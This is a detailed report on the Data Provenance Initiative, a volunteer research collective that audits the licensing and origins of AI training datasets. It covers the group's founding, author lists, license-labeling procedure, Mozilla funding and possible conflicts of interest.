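# The Data Provenance Initiative: Founding, Membership and Structure

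## What the Data Provenance Initiative is and how it was founded

The Data Provenance Initiative is a volunteer research collective that traces where AI training data comes from and on what terms people may use it. It went public on 25 October 2023 with an audit of 1,858 text datasets. Shayne Longpre, then a doctoral student at the MIT Media Lab, led the audit. Robert Mahari, who was working toward a law degree at Harvard and a doctorate at MIT, led its legal work. The group has since moved on to speech and video.

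### Datasets, collections and licenses

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. They first have it predict text from an enormous body of writing, much of it from the web. They then finetune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples of the behavior they want, such as questions with good answers. This set is called a finetuning dataset. In *Discit ergo est*, Mahari and Longpre (2025) point out that legal scholars have written a good deal about the web text but much less about data made specifically for AI.

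*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the paper that launched the collective, uses SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, as its typical case. SQuAD's makers took paragraphs from 539 popular Wikipedia articles and hired crowdworkers to write over 100,000 questions that the paragraphs answer. For example, one paragraph defines precipitation as water that falls under gravity, and a worker asked what causes precipitation to fall. Even this simple dataset has two layers by different authors, the Wikipedia text and the crowdworkers' questions.

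Developers usually finetune on collections, which package many datasets under one name. The Initiative's first audit includes 450 datasets from the Flan Collection, which Longpre and others built at Google.

A dataset license sets out what other people may do with a dataset. Copyright gives authors exclusive rights over their work, and a license passes some of those rights to others, usually with conditions. Mahari and colleagues sort the conditions by what a developer needs to know: whether commercial use is allowed, whether the developer must credit the source, and whether anything derived from the data must be released on the same terms (share-alike). Most licenses in circulation began as software licenses, and it is unclear how a term like "derivative work" applies to a model.

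A dataset's origins are lost gradually as people copy and repackage it. Someone writes a post on a forum. A research group scrapes the post, adds annotations and releases the result with a license. A second group adds that dataset to a collection and puts its own license on the whole collection. Someone else uploads a copy to a hosting site such as Hugging Face and fills in the license label. Mahari and colleagues found that uploaders often mistake the license on the accompanying code for a license on the data. A developer who finds this copy sees only one name and one license label. Share-alike terms are especially likely to be lost, because a collection may contain several that conflict, and the people who repackage the data frequently replace them, sometimes with looser conditions.

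*The Data Provenance Project* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023), a short workshop paper that preceded the launch, gives an example of such a chain. Google finetuned its model Flan-T5, which Longpre had helped to train, on some datasets with non-commercial licenses. The research group LMSYS then built a model on Flan-T5 and described the new model as "compatible with commercial usage". Whether the non-commercial terms bind the LMSYS model is an open legal question, but a company would not have learned this from the description.

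Longpre, Mahari and Obeng-Marnu (2024) describe data provenance as the discovery of "a piece of data's origin, source and history of ownership". Mahari and colleagues use the term more broadly to include the history of a dataset's licenses and its characteristics, such as its languages and topics.

### What prompted the project

By 2023 the leading AI companies were disclosing less about their training data. OpenAI withheld all details of "dataset construction" from its GPT-4 report, published that March, citing competition and safety. VentureBeat's *MIT, Cohere for AI, others launch platform to track and filter audited AI datasets* (2023), which covered the Initiative's launch, mentioned the complaints about that report. Mahari and colleagues cite Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 alongside GPT-4, and add that fewer researchers were publishing datasheets, a standard form for documenting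 a dataset. They see two disincentives to disclosure, the effort of crediting hundreds of sources and increased copyright scrutiny. The examples of OpenAI, Google and Meta make it easier to believe that disclosure declined, but the size of the decline is uncertain because Mahari and colleagues rely on examples and citations and do not count datasheets year by year.

By the time of the launch, copyright suits were under way against the image-generation company Stability AI, against GitHub, and against OpenAI, which the writers Paul Tremblay and Mona Awad sued on 28 June 2023. These cases concerned pictures, code and books that people had made for purposes other than training models. The Initiative began with finetuning data, and Mahari and colleagues thought that developers who used it without permission might have an even weaker legal defense. Their argument concerns fair use, the exception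 in US law that permits some copying without permission. Fair use depends in part on whether the copier puts the work to a new purpose. Training a language model on a novel is arguably a new purpose, but a finetuning dataset exists only to train models, so a developer who trains on it is using it as its makers intended. If fair use fails for that reason, the license determines what the developer may do, so developers need to know which license applies.

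Courts have since ruled on some related questions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews the decisions and concludes that judges have leaned toward treating training as transformative but have been less lenient when developers acquired their copies unlawfully. The leading cases concern books and photographs, so they do not test the argument about data that people made for training.

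Of the reasons for founding the project, unreliable license labels were the most closely related to its own work. In the workshop paper, Longpre and colleagues reported that 513 of the 1,556 tasks in Super-Natural Instructions had an "Unknown" license. In a random sample of 84 datasets with Hugging Face pages, they also found the wrong license on 49%, usually one more permissive than the true one. The sample was small, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, but even the low end would mean that more than a third of the labels were wrong. The full audit later reported error rates above 50% and omission rates above 70%.

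Some developers had already had licensing problems. The makers of WizardCoder, a programming model, licensed it for commercial use after training it on output from OpenAI's models, although OpenAI's terms forbid using such output to build competitors. The company MosaicML revised the license of a story-writing model after releasing it. Such mistakes are hard to undo because, as Longpre and colleagues note, developers cannot reliably remove data from a trained model.

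### From a workshop paper to the launch

No participant seems to have published a written account of the months before October 2023. It is not known who first proposed the audit, or how the legal and technical halves of the team came together. The best available evidence is a paper presented at a workshop on generative AI and law during the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning in Honolulu. The name was apparently not yet fixed, since the paper has "Project" in its title, while the conference program lists it as *The Data Provenance Initiative*, by Longpre (2023) and others.

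Much of the design was in place by then. The paper's nine authors had begun with nearly 40 collections and were using download counts from June 2023. They had a step-by-step procedure for finding a dataset's license and a plan for software that would summarize the sources behind any selection of data. The nine included Mahari and Sara Hooker, head of Cohere For AI, the research arm of the AI company Cohere. Alex "Sandy" Pentland, the MIT professor who supervised Longpre's doctorate, first appears as an author on the October paper.

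The team and its way of working may have come partly from Longpre's earlier career. Longpre's curriculum vitae lists a 2021 paper with Anthony Chen and Kartik Perisetla, who both worked on the first audit. It also lists volunteer work in 2022 for BigScience, an open collaboration that trained the language model BLOOM and published a 128-author paper on it. A volunteer audit with contributors from many institutions looks much like BigScience on a smaller scale, though Longpre does not make that connection in the curriculum vitae.

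By October the team had grown to 17 authors and the audit to 44 collections. Cohere posted the abstract of the launch paper on 25 October, under the names of Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2023); later citations also list Longpre first. The paper came with the Data Provenance Explorer, a public tool for searching the audited datasets and filtering them by license, source and other properties. A developer could, for example, select only the datasets that permit commercial use, download them, and generate a Data Provenance Card, a kind of bibliography for the data. The release shows some signs of haste, such as a placeholder address for the interactive charts in one version of the paper.

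Longpre and Hooker announced the project in a joint message, which VentureBeat quoted the same day. They wrote that they wanted to "tackle the data transparency crisis in the AI space" and called their work the "single largest audit to date". The paper's wording, "most extensive known public audit", is more careful because it doesn't rule out larger private audits by AI companies. Longpre also spoke to *The Washington Post* about the legal and ethical problems of training datasets and, in a remark MIT News reproduced, called poor documentation "a community-wide problem".

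### Founder, leader, co-lead

The description of Longpre as founder comes from Longpre's own curriculum vitae, which includes the sentence "I founded the Data Provenance Initiative" and lists the position as founder and lead from 2023. The biographies from the Federation of American Scientists and Stanford Law School, the latter written in the first person, describe Longpre as leading the Initiative but do not mention its founding. MIT Media Lab (2026) referred to "his Data Provenance Initiative" when it reported that Longpre, by then at Anthropic, had won a place on a list of young innovators.

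Accounts from elsewhere at MIT credit more than one person. MIT Sloan's *Bringing transparency to the data used to train artificial intelligence* says a "team of multidisciplinary researchers" created the Initiative, and calls Longpre "project co-lead" and Mahari "co-lead author". MIT News also treats the two as co-lead authors of the paper. MIT Sloan doesn't name the other project co-lead. Mahari is the obvious candidate, but the article gives Mahari a title only for the paper. None of these sources describes Mahari, Hooker or Pentland as a founder.

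According to the contribution statement at the end of Mahari and colleagues' paper, Longpre was the main designer and programmer of the Explorer and the data repository behind it, and led the audit's implementation, its analysis and the manual labeling. Mahari led the legal analysis and designed the license-labeling procedure. Both are core contributors, the paper's term for people who did hands-on work. Hooker and Pentland advised on the project's design and framing, and Hooker also directed experiments and helped with the writing and analysis.

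It seems fair, then, to call Longpre the founder, and Longpre and Mahari the joint leaders of the first audit. The founding claim rests on Longpre's own word, but the contribution statement fits it well and none of the other accounts contradicts it.

### MIT, Harvard and the uses of the name

The project developed across two research groups at the MIT Media Lab. Longpre and Mahari belonged to Human Dynamics, Pentland's group. William Brannon, Naana Obeng-Marnu and Jad Kabbara, all core contributors to the audit, worked at the Center for Constructive Communication. Cohere's author list also includes Deb Roy, the center's director, but the paper's own author list and contribution statement do not.

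Only Mahari lists a Harvard affiliation on the launch paper. According to a Harvard University biography, Mahari was in a joint program leading to a JD from Harvard Law School and a PhD from the Media Lab.

MIT calls its share of the work "Data Provenance for AI." MIT Media Lab's *Data Provenance for AI receives 2024 Infrastructure Fund award* describes it as a research project of the two groups, and the MIT Center for Constructive Communication lists it with the same description. The Media Lab's project page, *Data Provenance for AI*, names six people from MIT and mentions that volunteers from other institutions take part. However, a listing for a 2024 event in Davos by Imagination in Action puts the Initiative under MIT Connection Science, another program that Pentland directed.

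"The Data Provenance Initiative" is also the title of the 2023 paper, and people sometimes cite the paper when they mean the group. The 2024 version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* avoids this confusion because it is titled *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI*.

The collective has continued since the paper was published and most of the MIT project's original staff left. Of that staff, the Media Lab now lists only Pentland as a current member. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) lists a single shared affiliation, "Data Provenance Initiative", instead of the usual universities and companies. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) did the same that December. The workshop paper gave Longpre's MIT email as the contact address, while the launch paper and *Consent in Crisis* gave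 a Gmail account in the Initiative's name.

The Data Provenance Initiative is a different organization from the Data & Trust Alliance, a business consortium. The Alliance proposed data provenance standards for companies five weeks after the Initiative's launch, in *Leading Corporations Introduce Data Provenance Standards* (2023).

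## Who counts as a member and where the members come from

Neither the Initiative's papers nor its project pages at MIT and Cohere contain a membership list or explain how to join. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a definition, describing the Initiative as "a collective of independent and academic researchers volunteering their time". By this description, a member is a researcher who works without pay. The paper does not specify how much work a researcher must do to count as a member, or who decides.

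The author lists are the best substitute for a membership roll. They are good evidence that a person contributed to a paper, but much weaker evidence of who belongs to the group at any moment, since people can leave after a paper comes out or spend months on work that the group never publishes.

Author lists also miss people with looser ties to the Initiative. Katy Gero wrote a 2024 paper on data authenticity and consent with Longpre, Mahari and five other people from the Initiative's lists, but is not an author of any of the four papers compared below. Aviya Skowron gave feedback on both the first audit and *Consent in Crisis* but appears only in the acknowledgements. It is unclear from the papers whether either of them counts as a member.

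### Four author lists

The October 2023 audit had 17 authors. *Consent in Crisis*, a July 2024 study of how websites restrict AI crawlers, had 49, including 11 of the original 17. Longpre and colleagues' December 2024 audit of text, speech and video had 43, all of whom were among the 49.

The fourth paper, *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), studied model downloads from Hugging Face. Five of the nine authors give the Initiative as an affiliation, and the other four work at Hugging Face. The last row of the table counts only the five.

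| Paper | Authors | Already on an earlier list | New | Different people so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 17 | – | 17 | 17 |
| July 2024 | 49 | 11 | 38 | 55 |
| December 2024 | 43 | 43 | 0 | 55 |
| Late 2025 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 58 |

The figure "50+ volunteers" appears in Longpre's biography at the Federation of American Scientists. It fits the running total, but no single paper has 50 authors. The figure probably includes either everyone who had taken part up to then or volunteers who were not authors. The biography is undated but still lists Longpre as a PhD candidate, so the figure may be old, and it isn't evidence that 50 people are working on the initiative now.

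Almost all the growth came in the nine months after the launch, when 38 new names appeared. The fall from 49 to 43 is less informative. Hamidah Oderinwale, Cole Hunter, Hailey Schoelkopf, Caroline Chitongo, Hanlin Li and Daphne Ippolito are missing from the December list, but they may not have worked on speech and video.

Of the people on earlier lists, only Longpre and Campbell Lund appeared again in 2025. The other 53 had not necessarily left, since a study of download records needs fewer people than a study of 14,000 websites.

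### Machine learning researchers

Of the first three papers, only the 2023 audit lists its authors' employers. Six of its 17 authors were at MIT. Anthony Chen was at the University of California, Irvine, Tongshuang Wu at Carnegie Mellon, Xinyi Wu at Olin College, and Damien Sileo at the Lille center of Inria, the French computer science institute.

Five authors worked outside universities and public research institutes. Niklas Muennighoff was at the startup Contextual AI. Nathan Khazam and Kurt Bollacker were at MLCommons, a consortium best known for AI benchmarks. Luis Villa was at the software company Tidelift, and Sara Hooker was at Cohere For AI. Kartik Perisetla and Enrico Shippole listed no employer.

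Several of the machine learning researchers had built the kind of data that the group audits. Longpre had helped build the Flan Collection. Muennighoff was first author of the papers on two other large collections, xP3x and CommitPackFT, and Sileo had made Tasksource. By Mahari and colleagues' counts, the Flan Collection, xP3x, CommitPackFT and the larger of two Tasksource collections hold 1,482 of the 1,858 audited datasets, or about 80%. Seungone Kim and Seonghyeon Ye, who had helped make another audited collection, were on the Initiative's author list by July 2024.

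Some members already knew one another's work from BigScience, the open collaboration in which Longpre had volunteered. Longpre, Stella Biderman, Manan Dey and Vu Minh Chien co-wrote the 2022 paper on ROOTS, the BigScience training corpus, before they worked together on *Consent in Crisis*. Christopher Akiki, who first appears with the Initiative in 2025, and Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face also co-wrote the ROOTS paper. Ippolito and Longpre had co-written a 2023 guide to training data.

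This overlap makes it more likely that BigScience was a model for the Initiative, and it suggests that people joined through earlier collaborations. But the evidence is thin, because the overlap is only four people out of 49, and the ROOTS paper has dozens of authors in a field where many researchers have worked together at some point.

In 2023, Mahari and colleagues thanked Biderman, who is known for leading the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, for comments. By July 2024, Biderman was an author and adviser. The 2024 papers do not list their authors' employers, so readers cannot tell from them how the mix of employers changed when the group tripled in size.

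The late 2025 study again names employers, and each of its five Initiative authors also lists a university or institute: MIT for Longpre, the University of Edinburgh for Lund, the AI center ScaDS.AI in Leipzig for Akiki, the University of Southern California for Atharva Kulkarni, and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill for Emily Chen. Initiative members evidently hold their main posts elsewhere.

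### The legal researchers

Mahari and colleagues present the 2023 audit as a joint effort of "legal and machine learning experts". Their contribution statement lists legal analysis or advice for only two of the 17 authors. Mahari led the legal analysis, and Villa, an open-source lawyer, advised on copyright and licensing and helped write the legal discussion.

Nine months later, Mahari and Villa were still the only two credited with legal analysis. *Consent in Crisis*, which has 49 authors, lists Mahari as the lead on that work and Villa as the other contributor. Kevin Klyman, also an author, had done closely related work, reviewing the rules that 30 AI developers set for users of their models, but the paper credits Klyman with designing and reviewing annotations.

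The group also took advice from outside. Mahari and colleagues thank commenters including Katherine Lee, A. Feder Cooper and Peter Henderson, whose papers on copyright and generative AI they cite throughout their legal discussion. Even so, the audit depended on reading licenses and terms of service correctly, and it relied heavily on Mahari and Villa for this. The Initiative grew mostly by adding people to do technical work and annotation.

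### Cohere For AI

Hooker is the only author of the 2023 audit affiliated with Cohere For AI. Hooker directed experiments for that audit and was later one of five people who led the writing of *Consent in Crisis*. But none of the papers credits Cohere For AI itself with any part of the work.

Sources also disagree about what kind of body Cohere For AI was. Techzine's article on the launch, *Data Provenance Initiative addresses transparency issues AI*, calls it a nonprofit. In their December 2024 audit, Longpre and colleagues sort dataset creators by type and list Cohere For AI with Google DeepMind under industry labs. They put EleutherAI under research groups, the type that includes nonprofits. Hooker was an author of that audit, and "industry lab" better describes a company's research arm.

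### Did any institution join?

Press reports differed on who launched the initiative. Techzine credited "a group of leading institutions" and counted 12 "participating parties", among them MIT, Harvard Law School and Apple. VentureBeat's headline also credited institutions, naming MIT and Cohere For AI. McKay, in *Data Provenance Explorer Brings Transparency to AI Data Licensing & Attribution*, instead described a coalition of researchers from such institutions. Cohere, on its page for the paper by Mahari and colleagues, describes the project as involving "experts across 13 institutions".

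Mahari and colleagues list 11 affiliations in their paper, two of which are MIT and its Center for Constructive Communication. Counting those two as one gives ten organizations, rather than 12 or 13, and Apple is not among them.

All three figures may be counts of the places where the authors worked. Perisetla and Shippole list no affiliation. If each had an employer that no other author shared, the total would be 12 organizations, or 13 with the MIT center counted separately. Apple could then be where Perisetla or Shippole worked. Deb Roy, the extra author on Cohere's page, directs the MIT center and so adds no institution. This explanation is a guess, since neither Cohere nor Techzine gives the full list behind its number.

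Nothing else suggests that institutions themselves joined. The papers mention no agreement with a university or company, and no one who represents an employer in the group. The MIT Media Lab describes the other contributors as individuals, calling them "volunteer participants from other academic and non-academic institutions".

The case of MLCommons weakly suggests that members join as individuals rather than on behalf of their organizations. Khazam and Bollacker, both from MLCommons, were on the 2023 list but are not on the 2024 lists. If the consortium itself had been a member, one might expect it to have replaced them. However, the 2024 papers do not name employers, so a replacement would be hard to spot.

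MIT comes closest to being an institutional member, because the Media Lab ran its share of the work as a project with its own name. But that makes MIT the host of part of the project, which is different from a membership that Harvard or Apple could also hold. Hugging Face also has a claim, because the 2025 study relied on the company's internal download records, which no volunteer could have contributed alone. Yet the four Hugging Face employees involved list only the company as their affiliation, which suggests a partnership between two groups.

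It seems best to drop the phrase "member institution", because individuals joined and their employers were listed only as affiliations. This reading also fits the phrase "independent and academic researchers", which would otherwise be hard to reconcile with authors from Cohere For AI, Contextual AI and Tidelift, who presumably took part in their own capacity.

### Advisers and paid annotators

Advisers are hard to classify because some may have only commented on a plan. Bollacker's only credit in 2023 is for advice on "project design and framing", so it is doubtful that Bollacker counts as a member if membership means regular work.

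The Initiative's own practice is more generous, and there is little reason to exclude advisers as a class. Mahari and colleagues gave authorship to all five people who only advised, and wrote that every author had contributed something crucial. Three of the five were still on the list in July 2024, as were eight of the 12 core contributors, so advisers stayed about as often as the people who did the hands-on work. The two roles also overlap. Li and Ippolito were advisers on *Consent in Crisis*, but Li helped lead the design of the website annotation, and both worked on the annotations or their review.

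Paid annotators are a separate group. For *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre and colleagues hired 14 crowdworkers to label websites: eight in Pakistan, two in Bangladesh, and one each in Vietnam, the Philippines, the United States and Germany. They trained the workers, checked in with them daily and wrote separate guidelines for them and for the authors who annotated. The workers' names do not appear in the paper. For the 2025 study, Longpre and colleagues hired expert annotators.

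Members also did annotation work, as these crowdworkers did. In 2023, volunteers went through roughly 500 academic papers to record where each dataset's text came from, and *Consent in Crisis* credits many of its authors with annotation. But the crowdworkers were paid, while the authors volunteered. The Initiative defines itself by volunteering, so the crowdworkers were not members in its sense, even though the website study depended on more than 14,000 rows of their labels.

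Unpaid help did not always lead to authorship either. For the December 2024 audit, a committee of unnamed video experts, whom Longpre and colleagues describe as "non-author", suggested datasets to add. The committee is probably best seen as outside help, like the people in the acknowledgements.

### Where the leading people are now

In July 2026 the MIT Media Lab listed Longpre, Mahari and Brannon as former graduate students, Naana Obeng-Marnu as a former research assistant and Jad Kabbara as a former research scientist. Pentland remains at the lab with the title of professor post tenure.

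Longpre moved to Anthropic, one of the companies whose crawlers *Consent in Crisis* tracked. The move must have been fairly recent, since Longpre still gave MIT as an affiliation in the late 2025 study. The Media Lab's page does not show where Mahari, Brannon, Obeng-Marnu and Kabbara went. The last employer listed for Hooker in the Initiative's papers is Cohere For AI, in October 2023.

Members can stay in the Initiative after leaving MIT. Most of the Initiative's authors were never at the Media Lab, and Lund was at Edinburgh when the 2025 study appeared. But neither Hooker nor Mahari, who led the legal work on the first two papers, is an author of that study. Of the people who led or advised the first audit, only Longpre is on all four author lists.

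## How the work is organised and paid for

### Who did what in the first audit

Seventeen people wrote the October 2023 audit and divided the work by task, usually with one person in charge of each. Longpre oversaw the programming and manual labeling, and Mahari oversaw the legal analysis. Nathan Khazam led the labeling of licenses, using a procedure Mahari designed. Jad Kabbara led the search for the original source of each dataset's text. Naana Obeng-Marnu led the visual design, including the Explorer's interactive charts.

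Mahari and colleagues credit two more people with leading the automated work. Anthony Chen led the automatic labeling of topics and task types. Damien Sileo linked each dataset to its pages on GitHub, Hugging Face and similar sites, and collected the information there. Enrico Shippole prepared the finished data for release. The other four core contributors mostly added datasets, and William Brannon alone added eight of the 44 collections.

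The group used OpenAI's GPT-4 for some of the labeling. To find a dataset's topics, they gave the model 100 random examples and asked for up to ten topics. For text sources, doctoral students and postdocs read the papers, and the group used GPT-4 to search the same papers for any sources the readers might have missed.

Five people served only as advisers. Kurt Bollacker and Alex Pentland gave general advice on the project's design. Sara Hooker, Luis Villa and Tongshuang Wu also helped with the writing. Wu advised on data analysis and charts as well, and helped design the Explorer.

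### How a dataset gets its license label

The legal and technical halves of the team depended on each other most when labeling licenses. Mahari and colleagues set out five steps without applying them to a real dataset, but they are easy to apply to Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 instructions and answers that Stanford researchers generated with an OpenAI model.

1. The annotator gathers every license that anyone has reported for Alpaca on GitHub, Hugging Face and other sites.
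2. The annotator looks for a license that Alpaca's makers gave to the data itself. A license in the GitHub repository counts only if the repository connects it to the data, and a Hugging Face label counts only if the makers uploaded it. This rule guards against mistaking the license on the code for the license on the data.
3. The annotator records the type of license. For Alpaca this is CC BY-NC 4.0, a standard Creative Commons license. Other datasets have a custom license, a form for requesting permission, or no license that the annotator can find, in which case the label is "Unspecified".
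4. The annotator translates the license into three answers. Alpaca is for non-commercial use only, users must credit its makers, and they need not release derived data on the same terms. If a dataset has several licenses, the strictest answer to each question wins.
5. The annotator adds facts that a company's lawyers might want, such as who made the dataset and how widely other developers use it. Alpaca's most important extra fact is that its text came from OpenAI, whose terms forbid using such output to build competing models.

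OpenAI's terms are a contract, so they may not bind someone who only downloads Alpaca from Stanford. Mahari and colleagues count the terms as a non-commercial license in their statistics but acknowledge that this is disputable. They let users of the Explorer filter out OpenAI-generated data if they want to be careful.

Mahari and colleagues describe some of the labeling as the work of "legal experts". It is more likely that legal experts wrote the rules and other people applied them, since the contribution statement credits only Mahari and Villa with legal work and puts Khazam in charge of the labeling. That arrangement would suit a collection of 1,858 datasets, because the first three steps are mostly careful searching and the fourth is mechanical for a standard license. But almost a tenth of the recorded licenses are custom, and someone has to interpret each of them. Mahari and colleagues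 do not report how often two annotators would have given the same answer.

The labels record the terms that a dataset's makers chose, but the makers may not have owned everything they licensed, a problem no annotator could fix. Mahari and colleagues warn readers that the labels are not legal advice.

### Four ranks

The 2023 paper had two ranks, core contributor and adviser, while *Consent in Crisis*, with 49 authors, has four. It also divides the work into 16 tasks, such as collecting old versions of websites or forecasting future restrictions, and names one or more leads for each.

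| Rank in July 2024 | People | Led at least one task |
|---|---|---|
| Team lead | 4 | 4 |
| Top contributor | 11 | 7 |
| Contributor | 26 | 0 |
| Adviser | 8 | 4 |

The team leads were Longpre, Mahari, Ariel Lee and Campbell Lund. Longpre and colleagues do not define the ranks, which seem to describe a person's work on this one paper rather than a standing position in the group. Sileo, Shippole and Niklas Muennighoff were core contributors in 2023 but ordinary contributors in 2024. Rank also does not follow directly from the number of tasks led. Lund, a team lead, led one task, while Brannon, a top contributor, led three.

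Longpre was a lead on 11 of the 16 tasks, always with at least one other person. Mahari was a lead on six. Only three tasks had neither of them as a lead. Tobin South led the collection of the web data, and Lee led the retrieval of archived websites and the forecasting. This suggests a small central group that gives individuals responsibility for particular pieces of work, and a larger group that mostly designed, made or checked annotations.

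It is reasonable to guess that Longpre and Mahari also had the most say over what the group studied, though a list of who did the work is weak evidence of who could overrule whom. Neither contribution statement covers how the group chooses its projects, how it settles disagreements, or how much work someone must do to be listed as an author.

### Does the Initiative exist in law?

Mahari and colleagues call the group "a volunteer research and transparency initiative", and Longpre and colleagues call it a collective. Neither phrase specifies a legal form, such as a nonprofit corporation, and neither contribution statement lists a board or officers. It is unclear from these sources whether the Initiative is registered or has a charter.

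The Initiative won an award from the Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, but this does not establish whether the Initiative is a legal entity, because the rules did not require the whole team to be one. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *Data Futures Lab*, a page of answers for applicants, people could work as a team, but Mozilla would pay only one organization or individual, who would sign the agreement and be responsible for the money. The signatory did not need nonprofit status if the project had a charitable purpose.

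An informal group could therefore have won the award, as long as a university or one of the group's members signed. MIT seems the most likely signatory, because the MIT Media Lab announced that the award went to its own project, Data Provenance for AI. But Mozilla named the Data Provenance Initiative as the winner, and neither announcement identifies the signatory.

### The Mozilla award

Mozilla is the only funder that Longpre and colleagues name in *Consent in Crisis*. The money came from the Infrastructure Fund of Mozilla's Data Futures Lab, a program that supported new ways of giving people control over data. On 13 March 2024, Mozilla Foundation's *The Data Futures Lab welcomes its 2024 Infrastructure Fund awardees* announced five winners from more than 250 applications. Each would receive up to $50,000, plus support and training.

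Neither Mozilla nor MIT gave the actual sum in its announcement, but the maximum depended on the project's stage. The call for applications to Mozilla Foundation's *infrastructure fund* offered up to $10,000 for an idea, $25,000 for a project in development or testing, and $50,000 for one already in use. Letters of intent were due on 31 August 2023, eight weeks before the Explorer's launch. By the time of the announcement, the Explorer had been public for months, and Longpre, Obeng-Marnu and Brannon had presented the work in a speaker series run that January by Mozilla Foundation's *Data Futures Lab*. The maximum was therefore probably $25,000 or $50,000, depending on when Mozilla judged the project's stage.

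Tax records weakly support the lower figure. Grantable's *Mozilla Foundation*, a profile compiled from the foundation's US tax filings, lists the foundation's ten largest grant recipients for 2024, the smallest of which received $25,000. Neither MIT nor the Initiative is among them. If Mozilla paid the whole award to one of them that year, it was at most $25,000. But Mozilla may have recorded the payment in another year, and Grantable leaves out grants to individuals.

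The award's conditions suited the way the group already worked. Winners had to file a short final report and release their code under an open-source license and other material under a Creative Commons license. The group probably cannot get more funding from the same source, because the lab ran only from 2021 to 2024 and has ended as a separate program, according to Siegel Family Endowment's *Building a Human-Centric Data Economy*.

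### Annotators' pay and other costs

The Initiative's papers describe paid annotation more clearly than any other expense. For *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre and colleagues paid annotators $25 to $30 an hour, a rate they call well above industry standards. For the 2025 study of model downloads, the rate was $25 an hour.

The hourly rates do not give the total cost of annotation, but at the 2024 rates Mozilla's $50,000 award would buy roughly 1,700 to 2,000 hours of work, or 17 to 20 minutes for each of the nearly 6,000 websites that annotators labeled. The award could have covered a large part of the annotation for *Consent in Crisis*. It is unclear whether it did, because Longpre and colleagues thank Mozilla for supporting the Initiative in general and do not tie the money to any expense.

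The first audit also had costs, including OpenAI's charges for running GPT-4 on dataset samples and the text of the datasets' papers. The October 2023 version of the audit paper lists no funder, so it is not known who paid.

The largest contribution was surely the authors' own time. The Initiative did not pay them for it, but many had salaries or stipends from universities and companies. If any of them worked on the audits during the working day, their employers were supporting the project indirectly. Nobody has published an estimate of this support. It matters more for the group's independence than a single grant from Mozilla, because some of the employers and their products are within the audits' scope.

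### Auditing their own collections

Independence is a more direct concern in the first audit, because about 80% of the datasets came from four collections that Longpre (Flan), Muennighoff (xP3x and CommitPackFT) and Sileo (Tasksource) had helped compile. Including a second, smaller Tasksource collection of 229 datasets brings the total to 1,711 of 1,858, or about 92%.

The authorship of that last collection is less certain. Mahari and colleagues cite a 2015 paper on simple question-answering tasks as its source, but that paper is by Jason Weston and others who had no part in the audit. The citation is probably a mistake, since the collection has the same name as Sileo's own project.

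These figures make the overlap look worse than it is, because the people who compiled the collections did not make most of the datasets inside them. Mahari and colleagues count the Allen Institute for AI as helping to create 12% of all the audited datasets, the University of Washington 9% and Facebook AI Research 8%. When Khazam's team checked the license of a dataset in the Flan Collection, they were usually checking a decision by someone outside the Initiative. CommitPackFT is an exception, because Muennighoff's team assembled all of it. Its 277 datasets share a single task and cover 278 languages, so they appear to be one body of code divided by programming language.

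The authors also appear willing to criticize their own work. When Mahari and colleagues object to collections that combine datasets with conflicting share-alike terms, their first example is Longpre's Flan Collection.

The choice of what to audit is harder to defend. Mahari and colleagues write that experts selected the collections for their "widespread adoption and use in the community". Yet xP3x and the two Tasksource collections each had fewer than 1,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face, while the most popular collection, Dolly 15k, had about ten million. More than a dozen collections by other people were also below 1,000, so the team did not make an exception for its own. But xP3x and the Tasksource collections supply over half of the 1,858 datasets, and the audit's percentages generally count each dataset once, however few people use it. A panel with no collections of its own might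 have chosen differently and reached different percentages.

Familiarity with the data also helped, because the audit's purpose was to trace the sources of each collection, and the person who assembled a collection knows them. Muennighoff added "several large data collections" to the audit and Sileo added datasets, quite possibly their own.

The main safeguard is that the group published the whole audit, with links to the licenses it found. Readers can check a label against its license, or remove the five collections and recalculate if they doubt the selection. This is better protection than a promise of impartiality, but only if someone does the checking. The October 2023 version contains no declaration of interests, though its list of collections cites the papers behind them, so an attentive reader can discover the overlap.

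### Comparing AI companies

*Consent in Crisis* compares how often websites block the crawlers of different AI developers, including Cohere. Hooker, who headed Cohere's research arm when the Initiative began, advised on the paper. The paper lists no employers, so it does not show this connection. Its ethics statement covers consent and copyright but not the authors' ties to companies.

Hooker had little opportunity to influence the comparison, which Lee, Longpre and Nikhil Singh led. They used old copies of robots.txt files, in which site owners state what crawlers may visit, from a public archive, so an outsider can repeat the count. The results favour Cohere. In a sample of the largest websites in one training corpus, sites that fully blocked its crawler held 4.9% of the text, against 25.9% for OpenAI's. Longpre and colleagues do not credit Cohere for this difference, as they think many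 site owners had not heard of the smaller developers or had not kept their lists up to date.

A conflict of interest could affect the interpretation more easily than the numbers. Longpre and colleagues warn that growing restrictions will leave AI developers with less data, and that it will be older and less varied. Any company that trains models would like policymakers to hear that argument, and Hooker helped lead the writing. But they also give the other side plenty of room. They recommend better tools for website owners to refuse AI training, decline to say which restrictions developers should have to obey, and devote much of their concern to archives and academic researchers. Publishing the annotations and code protects less against a slanted interpretation than against a wrong count, so a plain statement of the authors' employers would have helped. It would help even more if Longpre leads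 a similar comparison while at Anthropic, whose crawler the study also tracked.

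## What the Initiative says it is for, and how far its work fits

In a 2023 paper, Mahari and colleagues wrote that the Initiative's goal was to "audit popular and widely used datasets" with guidance from experts in law and AI. They wanted the audit to improve "dataset transparency and responsible use" and support attribution, and they hoped it would help practitioners "make informed decisions".

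### Transparency, attribution and informed use

The Initiative's three aims are distinct. Transparency means knowing what is in the data. Attribution means crediting the people who made it. Informed use means a developer can judge the legal and ethical risk of training on it.

A developer can achieve one of these goals without the others. A company could know that SQuAD's paragraphs come from Wikipedia and its questions from crowdworkers without crediting anyone. Another company could credit every dataset it uses but train a commercial product on data licensed only for non-commercial use.

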